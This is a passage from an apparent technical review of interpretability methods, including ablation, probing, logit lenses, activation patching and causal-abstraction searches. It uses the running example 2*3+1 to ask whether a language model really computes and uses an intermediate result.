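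Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this explanation by changing a signal gradually. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They then set these neurons to a range of values, or doses. A dose λ of 1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value for the opposite version of the statement, and 0 is halfway between. A backup that switches on only after a loss should contribute a constant amount at first and more beyond some point. Instead, the contribution E of most later units followed a nearly straight line between the two normal values:

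E(λ) = own + γλ.

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those, meaning that they worked against the verdict in the undamaged model and stopped doing so as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. The study covers only one task and one answer position, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve could also fit.

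The dose scale shows again why zeroing misleads. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false version. The midpoint is 4, and each unit of λ changes the value by 1. For the true statement, setting the neuron to 0 corresponds to λ = −4, far beyond the value for the false version. For the false statement, it corresponds to λ = +4, which exaggerates the normal signal. The experimenter meant to delete the signal, but in both cases zeroing produces a strong signal for "false".

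Ahmad and colleagues argue that this standing opposition explains compensation in general, including in the Mary and John circuit, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight line. Gong and colleagues describe the backups there as dormant. Both processes may contribute. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one by one, and the opposition nearly disappeared while the backup heads' response grew. But the backup heads did not respond in the same way when the researchers cut only the direct path to them, so losing that input alone does not explain their response.

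Joint ablation can find backup heads, which compensate when the main heads are removed. Gong and colleagues remove each candidate head twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. This ranking places a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the undamaged model. The figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing, when they removed sets of three other heads in place of the main heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depth. They also removed the main heads while holding the backups at their original outputs. The model's preference for the right name then dropped sharply, which confirms that the backups had been making up for the loss.

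### When general damage looks specific

If removing a component hurts performance on a task, the component may be something every task needs, not something that performs that task in particular. Comparing the result with the effect of removing random components doesn't rule this out. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for the components that matter most on six tasks in five models. For most tasks, removing these components did more damage than removing random ones of the same number and type. But removing the components found for a different task was almost as harmful. With one of their two search methods, removing a task's own set of heads and MLP blocks lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the other tasks' sets did.

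The sets of components for different tasks overlapped heavily. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the sets for all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLP blocks. Sets of individual MLP neurons were much more specific. Removing a task's own set lowered its score by 29.4 points more than removing the other tasks' sets did. However, on average only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a given prompt also mattered for at least half of the other prompts in that task. A neuron that stands out in a plot for 2\*3+1 may therefore matter little for 4\*5+2.

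Addition was the exception among the heads and MLP blocks. Removing those that were in the set for addition but not in another task's set eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. This is good evidence that the model relies on these components for addition, but it doesn't show what they contribute. If an ablation spoiled the answer to 2\*3+1 in the same selective way, the model could have lost the product, the 1, or the step that adds them.

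## If the intermediate result can be decoded, is it being computed?

An intermediate result that can be decoded from a model's hidden states was not necessarily computed by the model. A decoder that finds a 6 in the hidden states for 2\*3+1= may have computed the 6 itself from the digits in the prompt. It can also find a 6 that the model computed but never uses, or miss one that the model stores in a form the decoder can't read.

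### How a probe can do the multiplication itself

To train a probe for the product, we run the model on many prompts, record the hidden state h at one layer and one token, and label each state with the product in its prompt. A linear probe gives every possible product p a score,

s(p) = w(p)·h + b(p),

and picks the product with the highest score. Training adjusts w(p) and b(p) until the picks match the labels as often as possible. We then measure accuracy on held-out prompts, which played no part in training.

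Linear probes seem too simple to calculate anything, but they can multiply. Suppose the state at the 3 contains only the two factors, a and b, with a separate direction for each possible digit in each place. A weighted sum can then read off any function of a single digit, including its logarithm, so training could arrive at these scores:

s(p) = 2 ln p · (ln a + ln b) − (ln p)².

For each product p, ln p is a constant, so the score is linear in what the state contains. It is highest when ln p = ln a + ln b, which means p = ab. When the factors are 2 and 3, the scores for 5, 6 and 7 are 3.18, 3.21 and 3.19, so the probe picks 6 even though the state contains only a 2 and a 3.

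Whether we notice this depends on which prompts we hold out, and a random split is useless. In 2\*3+1, the state at the 3 can't depend on the digit that comes later, so the 729 prompts of the form a\*b+c give only 81 different states at the second factor. If 2\*3+1 is in the training set and 2\*3+4 is in the test set, we test the probe on a state it was trained on.

Holding out whole pairs of factors is better. If 2\*3 and 3\*2 never occur in training, a probe that has memorised the multiplication table fails on them, but one that adds the logarithms of the factors may not. To test for that as well, we can train only on prompts in which neither factor is a 3, so that the probe never learns what a 3 contributes. The training data still includes the product 12, from 2\*6, so the probe should be able to decode 12 from 3\*4 if the model has a code for 12 that doesn't depend on the factors. This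 works less well for 6, because the only remaining pairs are 1\*6 and 6\*1, and the probe may learn to detect the digit 6 instead of the product. A probe that adds logarithms could also still pass if the model's codes for digits lie in numerical order, because it could then estimate the contribution of a 3 from those of 2 and 4.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. They studied probes that read parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag, the same one wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

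| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one could learn nearly any labelling, so we learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

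*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are poor stand-ins for linguistic tasks because the best possible model for a control task is a pure memoriser. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Random tags depend on word identity, which hidden states contain, so a high control score isn't due to the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who has the hidden states. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule then scores worse, even if it ends up accurate.

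More recent work designs control labels to test for shortcuts a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of written reasoning will succeed. Patching works more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than the shuffled control. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

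For multiplication, we could assign each pair of factors a random product, so that 2\*3 always counts as 35. This control exposes memorising if the same pairs occur in training and testing. But if we hold out whole pairs, no probe can predict their random products, so control accuracy falls to about chance and a probe that multiplies the digits itself looks highly selective. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. This does not follow for products, because the state may encode only the factors.

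### The logit lens and its trained variants

The logit lens needs no training, so it can't learn to multiply. It applies the model's own final normalisation and output matrix W to the hidden state after layer ℓ:

p(ℓ) = softmax(W · Norm(h(ℓ))).

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities for every token. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) points out that applying the lens effectively assumes that the remaining layers add nothing. The lens therefore detects a 6 only if the model stores it in roughly the form it would use to write "6". *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tracks the probability of the right intermediate value from token to token to see whether the value emerges gradually or suspiciously early.

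The tuned lens corrects for later layers with a trained matrix A(ℓ) and vector b(ℓ) for each layer:

p(ℓ) = softmax(W · Norm(A(ℓ)h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))).

A tuned lens translates a hidden state before decoding it, and is trained to make the resulting prediction match the model's final output. This is a drawback for 2\*3+1, where the final output is 7, because a linear decoder can do addition. The tuned lens might add a stored 6 and a stored 1 to get 7 before the model does. A Jacobian lens also translates the state before decoding it, using a matrix that approximates how small changes in the state affect a later layer.

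Any result from a lens needs a baseline for comparison. For example, Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues often found the product at the top of the ranking in some layer, but to interpret that, we would need to know how often a wrong product of similar size also reaches the top.

### Looking for a 6 in Huginn

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, searched Huginn for this kind of hidden step, with 2\*3+1 among their examples. They gave the model short arithmetic questions, along with an instruction and four examples that made it answer without written steps. They ran it with 16 recursion steps, which unrolls it to 2 + 4·16 + 2 = 68 blocks. After each block, they decoded the last token's state with the logit lens and with what they call the coda lens, which first passes the state through Huginn's closing blocks.

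Over 100 questions, the rank of the model's final answer oscillated strongly from block to block. With the logit lens, the answer ranked well after most of the repeated blocks but badly after the fourth, whereas with the coda lens it ranked well only after the fourth. The logit lens decoded the state after the fourth block as words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens decoded the same state as "6", "5", "1", "7" and "2". The oscillations therefore reflect which decoder suits which block, rather than steps of a calculation. They fit Blayney and colleagues' finding that a settled loop can keep cycling through different states, one for each layer. The coda lens probably works best after the fourth block because that is the only repeated block whose output the closing blocks normally receive.

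To look for the intermediate result, Lu and colleagues used the 67 of 2,000 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. Huginn answered only 19% of the 2,000 correctly. At each recursion step, the researchers compared the ranks of the intermediate result, the final result and an unrelated token, "the", using the logit lens on the third repeated block and the coda lens on the fourth. If Huginn computed 6 and then 7, the 6 should have risen in the ranking first. Instead, both results rose quickly in the first few steps, with the final result ahead.

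The one exception was at around step 6, where the order of the two results reversed in most examples. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may be re-evaluating its answer based on the intermediate result, but they leave this to future work. The reversal is hard to reconcile with their statement that the final result was consistently ahead.

The baseline, "the", is weak because any digit should outrank it once the state reflects that the answer is a number. A digit that is neither in the prompt nor a result would have been a better comparison. Lu and colleagues also chose the two blocks that best matched the final prediction, which favours the final result. However, the other blocks showed no sign of hidden steps either. Averaging over 67 questions can blur steps that occur at different times.

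Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still take hidden steps that are too subtle or too distributed for these tools to detect, and they recommend activation patching as a next step. Wang and Reid found that, on eight prompts, the logit lens's top token in Huginn's repeated blocks matched the token the model then produced at only 15% to 25% of positions, compared with 63% after the closing blocks. The lens could therefore easily miss an intermediate result such as 6 in the repeated blocks.

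Test scores also give little sign of hidden steps. Without written reasoning, Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 3.11% at four recursion steps to 4.93% at 32, then stopped improving. With written reasoning, it was 24.87% or 38.13%, depending on how strict the grading was. In a course project, von Busch (2026) found that decoded answers sometimes changed from wrong to right across recursion steps. This could happen if the model gradually refined one answer, without computing an intermediate result.

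### Numbers hidden behind dots

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, had more success with two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They put meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer, which often made the models more accurate. On small systems of equations, for example, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 31% to 61%.

When a question asked for a sum, such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, the logit lens showed numbers at the dots. The first number was easiest to read at the early dots and the second at later ones, and the sum appeared in the late layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek answered incorrectly, both numbers still appeared but the sum didn't, which suggests that it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

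Brauer and colleagues then tried to recover the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. For each layer and dot, they subtracted the average reading across examples, which removes tokens that score highly whatever the question. They added up what was left and ranked the tokens by the total. In correctly answered examples, the intermediate values were among the top two candidates 35% to 85% of the time, depending on the task and model. The figure rose to between 82% and 94% when another language model interpreted the 50 highest-ranked tokens, but was about 1% when they shuffled the lists between examples.

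The higher figures partly reflect what the second model could infer. On the atomic-number questions, it identified both numbers in 82.3% of DeepSeek's examples. Without the words in the list, this fell to 36.4%, about the same as the 35.2% from the ranking alone. When Brauer and colleagues kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, the second model still named both correctly 39.2% of the time, presumably by recognising the elements. They conclude that it mostly chose among numbers in the list, but the figures from the ranking alone are a safer measure of what the hidden states contain. The equations are the most convincing case because there are no facts to recall, and the ranking alone recovered the intermediate value in 82.1% of DeepSeek's examples.

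They also tested whether DeepSeek uses this information. They paired atomic-number questions that differed only in the first element, then copied the keys and values at the filler from one run into the other. Copying all 53 filler positions moved the other question's answer up by 70 places in the ranking, from 88th to 18th. Copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable moved it up by 65 places, while copying the other 41 moved it up by 12 places. So the positions that the lens could read were the ones that mattered. But the copied activity may contain "tungsten" as well as 74, so the test doesn't prove that the model used the number itself. Complete changes of answer were also uncommon, and in the equations task DeepSeek gave the other question's answer in 6.4% of cases.

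### Arithmetic with and without written steps

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used linear probes on problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?", where the model needs B=5 to reach A=6. They trained a separate probe for each combination of token, layer and variable on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others. No calculation in the test set, such as 2+3, appeared in the training set.

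The problems mix addition and subtraction, which limits what a linear probe can calculate itself. If the state contains only the sign and the two digits, each stored separately, a linear probe can't get 3+1, 3+2, 6−1 and 6−2 all right. Changing the last digit from 1 to 2 must move the probe's answer from 4 to 5 after "3+" and from 5 to 4 after "6−", but in a linear probe that change always shifts the score for 5 relative to the score for 4 by the same amount.

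These are the highest accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B at any token and layer:

| Output | Value | While reading the problem | After starting to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | B (intermediate) | 50.5% | 100% |
| Written steps | A (final) | 17.9% | 100% |
| Answer only | B (intermediate) | 69.1% | 79.2% |
| Answer only | A (final) | 40.8% | 80.7% |

Kudo and colleagues conclude that the model works out its answers while it writes the steps. The two scores of 100% are weak evidence for this, because accuracy rises only a few tokens before the value appears in the text, and a model that is about to write the correct 5 must already hold information about it. The low accuracy for A during reading is more informative. Probes on several other models scored 17.8% there, which suggests that they were guessing the most common digit.

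The intermediate result was partly decodable during reading, so Kudo and colleagues tested whether the model used it by activation patching. They copied in activations from a problem with different numbers, one equation and four layers at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching "B=2+3" in the problem had almost no effect on the value of B that the model later wrote, but patching the same equation in the written solution did change it. So although a probe can often find the 5 while this model reads the problem, the model apparently doesn't use that 5 when it writes the value of B. In some other models, patching the equation in the problem had a weak effect.

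Probes can also decode values the model doesn't need. In problems with an extra variable C that doesn't affect the answer, probes decoded C 43.7% of the time and B 47.7% while the model was reading. The difference grew only once the model began to write a solution that includes B and leaves out C. Kudo and colleagues take the low accuracy for C as a sign that the model may skip unnecessary calculations, but during reading the accuracy for B was almost as low.

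In the answer-only format, which is closest to 2\*3+1, the model answered correctly 77.8% of the time. During reading, B was easier to decode than A, as we would expect if the model forms the intermediate result first. But each decoding score is the best over many tokens and layers, so the scores don't show where or in what order the two values formed.

### Plotting features over tokens

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to decode hidden states. A typical feature has the strength

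f = max(0, w·h + b),

where the autoencoder learns the direction w from many texts. Plotting f over tokens has two advantages over plotting a raw coordinate. If we rotate the hidden state and w together, the curve stays the same, so it doesn't depend on arbitrary axes. And because most features are zero at most tokens, we can look up the texts that activate one and give it a label.

A feature's label is still a guess. Suppose a feature labelled "six" peaks at the 3 in 2\*3+1. It may respond to the product or to any 3 that follows a 2, so we need to check that it is active for 1\*6 and inactive for 2\*4. Readable labels are not evidence of learned computation, since Heap and colleagues found them in random networks. The plot also leaves out any part of the state the autoencoder can't rebuild, and a peak doesn't show that later layers use the feature.

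### When theory predicts the picture

A picture is much stronger evidence if a theory has specified it before anyone looks at the hidden states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on text from hidden Markov models, simple machines that move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. To predict the next token as well as possible, an observer has to keep track of how likely the machine is to be in each state. If η is the row of these probabilities and the observer sees token x, the updated row is

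η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1).

The matrix T(x) contains the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another. The vector 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For a machine with three states, each η is a point in a triangle. For the chosen machine, Mess3, the points form a fractal.

Shai and colleagues used linear regression to map the transformer's 64-coordinate hidden states to the predicted points, and the mapped states formed the fractal. Because the regression was fitted to reproduce that shape, they needed controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone did not produce it. A regression fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they kept the fractal but shuffled which input belonged to which point, the regression mapped every state to the centre of the triangle.

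The shuffled control matters most, because a fractal is easy to produce. If a state moved halfway towards one of three corners after each token, its positions would form a fractal called the Sierpinski triangle, even though the state tracked no probabilities. The theory also predicts where the point for each input should be.

Even so, the Mess3 result has a simpler explanation. The points in the plot closely reflect the next-token probabilities, which the model has to represent anyway. Shai and colleagues therefore also tested a process called Random-Random-XOR, which has 36 possible beliefs, many with identical next-token predictions. The distances between the transformer's hidden states matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) far better than the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). They had to combine the hidden states of all layers to recover these beliefs, because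 the last layer had lost some of the distinctions between them. This loss is consistent with the theory, since the last layer needs only the next-token prediction.

These transformers are tiny. The forum version of *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* says that the researchers had not explicitly tested whether the model's own updates follow the formula. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes how attention could carry out a restricted form of those updates. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to two interacting agents and predicts that the beliefs about each agent remain separable if they start out uncorrelated. It reports that linear probes recover these beliefs on held-out data and that the network relies on them.

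Similarly, if a model stores the product of two numbers, its states after reading 2\*6 and 3\*4 should be more alike than its states after 2\*6 and 2\*5. If it stores only the factors, we would expect the opposite.

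## Which experiments show that the model uses the intermediate result?

Swapping the intermediate result for a different one tests directly whether the model uses it. If the model computes 2\*3+1 using the intermediate result 6, replacing the 6 with an 8 should change the answer from 7 to 9. Removing activity by ablation or reading it with a probe doesn't give such a specific prediction.

### Activation patching step by step

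Most swaps are forms of activation patching. We need two prompts with the same format and number of tokens, such as 2\*3+1= and 2\*4+1=. Researchers call one the clean prompt and the other the corrupted prompt. Then we:

1. Run the clean prompt and record the hidden state at one place, for example at the second factor after layer 10.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and measure how strongly the model prefers the clean answer, 7, to the corrupted answer, 9.
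3. Run the corrupted prompt again, overwrite the hidden state at that place with the recorded one, and let the model recompute everything that depends on it.
4. Measure the preference again, then repeat for other places and other pairs of prompts.

The normalised effect is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

A patch's effect is 0 if it leaves the preference unchanged and 1 if it fully restores the clean preference. Suppose we measure the preference as the log-probability of 7 minus that of 9, and get 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 2.6 in the patched run. The effect is (2.6 + 3)/(4 + 3), or 0.8. The two log-probabilities are equal at an effect of 3/7, or about 0.43, so the model switches from 9 to 7 above that. A patch with an effect of 0.4 raises the preference from −3 to −0.2, but the model still answers 9. If the preference is nearly the same in the clean and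 corrupted runs, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio means little.

Copying clean activity into the corrupted run tests whether that activity is enough to restore the clean answer, while copying corrupted activity into the clean run tests whether the model needs the clean activity there. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the clean prompt is 2\*3+1, the corrupted prompt is 2\*4+5, and one place in the model carries only the product. Copying the 6 into the corrupted run gives 6+5=11 instead of 7, so the clean product isn't enough to restore the clean answer. Copying the 8 into the clean run gives 8+1=9, so the model does need the clean product to get 7.

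The reverse can happen when the corrupted prompt contains no competing product, for instance because letters replace the digits. If two attention heads both supply the 6, restoring either one may bring back the 7, even though the clean run can produce the 7 with only one of them.

### Choosing a donor that separates the explanations

If we copy activity from the prompt 2\*4+1 into the prompt 2\*3+1 and the model answers 9, we can't tell from the answer whether the activity contained the intermediate result, 8, to which the model added the 1 from 2\*3+1, or already contained the final answer, 9.

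A better donor is 2\*4+5, which holds the product 8 and answers 13. The recipient, 2\*3+1, holds 6 and answers 7. Now each explanation predicts a different answer:

| Recipient's answer after the swap | What the copied activity supplied |
|---|---|
| 7 | Nothing that changed the answer |
| 9 (8+1) | The product |
| 11 (6+5) | The last digit |
| 13 | The finished answer, or both the product and the last digit |

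An answer of 9 is the decisive result, because neither prompt gives it alone. Any other number suggests that the swap disturbed the model.

The token position and layer of the swap matter too. At the second factor, the state can't yet contain the 5 or the 13. But in an early layer it may contain little more than the digit 4. Copying it would then be like changing the prompt to 2\*4+1, and the model would answer 9 no matter where it computes the product.

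The donor 4\*2+5 avoids this problem. Its product is also 8 and its answer is also 13, but if the copied state supplies only the second factor, the recipient should answer 2\*2+1=5. An answer of 9 then means that the state supplied more than the second factor. It could still have supplied both factors, 4 and 2, for later layers to multiply, which would also give 9. At the equals sign, copying the whole state may transfer the last digit, 5, along with the product, so that the recipient answers 13. In both cases, we would have to copy only part of the state to isolate the product.

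### The same test on models with known routes

He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, ran this kind of test on small language models. Their main model has 6.9 million parameters and four modules that can exchange information only through a shared channel, called a workspace after a theory of consciousness. One module reads records of who holds each object, and another reads records of where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the model needs the holder's name from the first module and that person's location from the second. The name is the intermediate result, like the 6 in the earlier example.

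In He and Wu's example, the recipient's records place Jeff, who holds the football, in the room and Bill in the hospital. In the donor's records, Bill holds the football and is in the kitchen. He and Wu replaced the message from the recipient's first module with the donor's. The model should output "room" if it doesn't use the new message, "kitchen" if it copies the donor's finished answer, and "hospital" if it combines the name Bill with the recipient's records.

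He and Wu trained four models, from two random initialisations on each of two data sets, and tested each on 512 cases. Models trained on the same data set shared test cases, so the 2,048 runs cover 1,024 different cases. He and Wu selected cases with three different predicted answers, using a rule that did not depend on any model's output. They fixed the cases, the place of the swap and the scoring before they evaluated the models, and they included cases that a model got wrong without any swap. The models gave the combined answer in 1,990 of the 2,048 runs (97.2%), compared with 9 without the swap.

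He and Wu had also used these panels for four models trained on less data, so the panels were not entirely new. The researchers had fixed the random seeds, the test cases and the place of the swap before training those four models. With the swap, the four models gave the combined answer in 1,371 of 2,048 runs, compared with 190 without it. Their score was lower than the main models' mostly because of ordinary mistakes, since the output after the swap matched the model's own answer to the combined facts in 90% to 96% of cases. On a second panel of new cases, the main models gave the combined answer 1,969 times.

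He and Wu also checked whether the test could detect the alternative by training two models that differed only in their data. For the first, they randomised the answering module's records during training, so only the sending module could work out the answer. Both models failed when the workspace was ablated. With an ordinary donor, whose own answer was also the combined answer, both switched to that answer in all 512 cases. Ablation and an ordinary patch therefore didn't distinguish the models. With a donor whose own answer differed from the combined answer, the first model always gave the donor's answer and the second always gave the combined answer.

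A swap can also reveal a route that ablation misses because another route compensates. In two models with a second connection between the modules, switching off the workspace reduced correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512. But swapping one message produced 76 and 134 new combined answers, while random changes of the same size produced 3 and 2.

The result was weaker in an ordinary pretrained transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, where the swap raised combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. The intermediate result there was a name the model had already written, so the experiment doesn't test a hidden step like the 6.

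### At which recursion step does the swap stop working?

In a looped model, we can try the swap at each recursion step. We run the donor and the recipient from the same random starting state, copy the donor's state at the second factor into the recipient after step k, run the remaining steps, and record whether the recipient answers 9. If the swap works up to step 8 and fails from step 9, the rest of the model has probably read the product from that token by then.

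A swap at an early step can also fail because the model rebuilds the 6, as Huginn rebuilt content that Wang and Reid removed. We should therefore also hold the donor's state in place from step k onwards. If this gives 9 and the single swap doesn't, the model had rebuilt the 6.

To test whether the model computes the 6 before the 7, we can run a second series of swaps at the equals sign and find the first step at which the recipient answers 13. If the model computes the product first, these swaps should start working at about the time the swaps at the second factor stop working. If they start working much earlier, the model may have formed its answer without first computing the product.

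He and Wu could follow the timing closely because their modules exchange messages in four rounds and read each other's messages one round later. In the models with less training data, swapping the first message gave 16 to 27 combined answers out of 128, swapping the second gave 31 to 41, and swapping the first three together gave 81 to 96. Swapping the fourth message, which no module reads, changed nothing.

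They also found the step at which the swapped name took effect. In the main models, they kept the donor's message but restored the original query that the answering module used to search its own records in the last round. This brought back the original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they removed a direct connection between the last search and the output, the models read the name over several rounds. In a subset of tests on those models, restoring only the last query brought back the original output in 487 of the 547 cases where the swap had changed it, and restoring the last three queries did so in 546. A small change in design can therefore spread a model's use of an intermediate result over several steps.

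### Controls for the copied activity

Inserting any outside vector into a model's hidden states may change its answer just by disturbing the model, so copying experiments need controls. The simplest control is to copy a state onto itself, which should change nothing. We can also insert a random vector of the same length, or a real state from the wrong prompt.

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, show what such controls can reveal. They trained a linear map to translate hidden states from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model into those of a 410-million-parameter one. After scaling all states to the same length, the translated and real states had a cosine similarity of about 0.97. They then inserted the translations into the larger model while it answered 396 questions that require several steps of reasoning. These are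 the shares of answers that contained the right word or phrase:

| Inserted into the larger model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% |
| Its own states | 8.8% |
| Translated states, added at low strength | 9.3% |
| Translated states, replacing its own | 0.3% |
| Translated states, rescaled and replacing its own | 0.8% |
| Translated states from the wrong prompts | 0.5% |
| Random vectors of the same length as its own | 0.0% |

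The self-copy shows that the code for inserting states did no damage. The small gain from adding the translations was well within the statistical uncertainty (95% interval −0.4 to +1.3 percentage points). The translated states had an average length of about 0.85, compared with 68.7 for the model's own, but correcting the length barely helped.

Translations from the right prompts did no better than those from shuffled prompts. The table therefore doesn't support Zhang and Xin's interpretation of the failure with shuffled prompts as evidence that the match between state and prompt matters. If translations from the right prompts had scored well and those from the wrong prompts badly, the comparison would have shown that information about the particular question had reached the larger model.

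This result comes from one pair of models and one layer, and the larger model rarely answered correctly to begin with. Still, a state that closely resembles the model's own can be useless to it. A cosine similarity of 0.97 may come mostly from what all the states share, while the part that distinguishes one question from another is wrong.

### Scoring a proposed algorithm

To score many swaps at once, researchers write down the algorithm they think the network follows. In our example, it first computes the product p = a\*b and then the answer p + c. We intervene on this algorithm by running it on the recipient's digits but setting p to the donor's value, which gives 8+1=9. The matching swap in the network is called an interchange intervention. If the network and the algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

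*Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. This accuracy needs a baseline, because a network whose output never changes after a swap can still match the algorithm when the donor and the recipient have the same intermediate result. With factors from 1 to 9, two random prompts have the same product about 3% of the time. If the intermediate result is a balanced yes-or-no property, two random prompts have the same result half the time.

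Distributed alignment search, a method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, learns which part of the hidden state to swap. The researcher chooses a number of directions v(1), …, v(k), all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. The swapped state is

h′ = h(recipient) + Σ [(h(donor) − h(recipient))·v(i)] v(i).

The state takes the donor's values along these directions and keeps the recipient's values everywhere else. Training adjusts only the directions, not the network's weights, until the network gives the answers that the algorithm predicts. At the equals sign of 2\*3+1=, this might carry over the donor's 8 without its 5 or 13.

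The search favors directions that make the model produce a 9, so it may find a way to produce a 9 that the model never uses on its own. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement under interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable of the algorithm.

### A search flexible enough to fit random networks

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the search can use any reversible map instead of straight directions, then under certain assumptions such a map can align any algorithm with any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that every layer retains all information about the input and has, for each possible output, some hidden state that leads to it. The map can then identify what each prompt contains and convert the swapped variables back into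 a hidden state that produces the predicted answer, so the map performs the computation that we wanted to find in the network.

Their experiments also included networks that can't do the task. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed intermediate variable was which of the two names is repeated. With a flexible map, the interchange accuracy reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around step 3,000 of its training, but the most flexible map they tested fitted almost perfectly at every stage. Straight directions came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model.

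The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that a search will find it or that it will work on new inputs. But Sutter and colleagues measured the accuracy on held-out data, so testing on new prompts is not a sufficient safeguard. They suggest returning to the older debate about probes, in which researchers tried to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

Restricting the search to straight directions helps, but it assumes that the model stores its variables along such directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that clearly don't, but reports no known example of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. It also notes that some neuroscientists consider even arbitrary linear maps too permissive.

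### A straight direction can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear search can join two unrelated parts of the hidden state. In its thought experiment, a model correctly chooses "is" or "are" based on whether the subject is singular or plural. The model also has an added neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but no later part of the model reads that neuron. Yet a swap can make gender appear to control the verb.

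We can see this with two coordinates. Let the first be −2 for a man and +2 for a woman, and let the second be −1 if the model will write "is" and +1 if it will write "are". The recipient, "The man next to the counter", has the state (−2, −1), and the donor, "The woman next to the counter", has (2, −1). They differ by (4, 0). If we swap along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, the recipient moves by (2, 2) and becomes

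(−2, −1) + (2, 2) = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now +1, so the model writes "are". The diagonal turned a difference in gender into a change in number, which the model itself never does.

The same thing could happen with 2\*3+1. One direction might distinguish prompts by their product even though no later layer uses it, and another might raise the answer. A search that combines the two could produce an answer of 9. Sutter and colleagues report that distributed alignment search, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, finds such false features in both two-digit addition and grammatical agreement.

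Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion in 2024. In their case, the direction that changed the output was dormant, meaning that it stayed at zero on ordinary inputs and became active only because of the swap. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention can be valid even if it uses parts of the state that later layers ignore. This is a fair reply, since a learned direction for a real feature may include some of these parts without depending on them, but it is less convincing when the effect disappears without them. In the gender example, the second coordinate is the same for both prompts, so the whole effect depends on the neuron that the model ignores.

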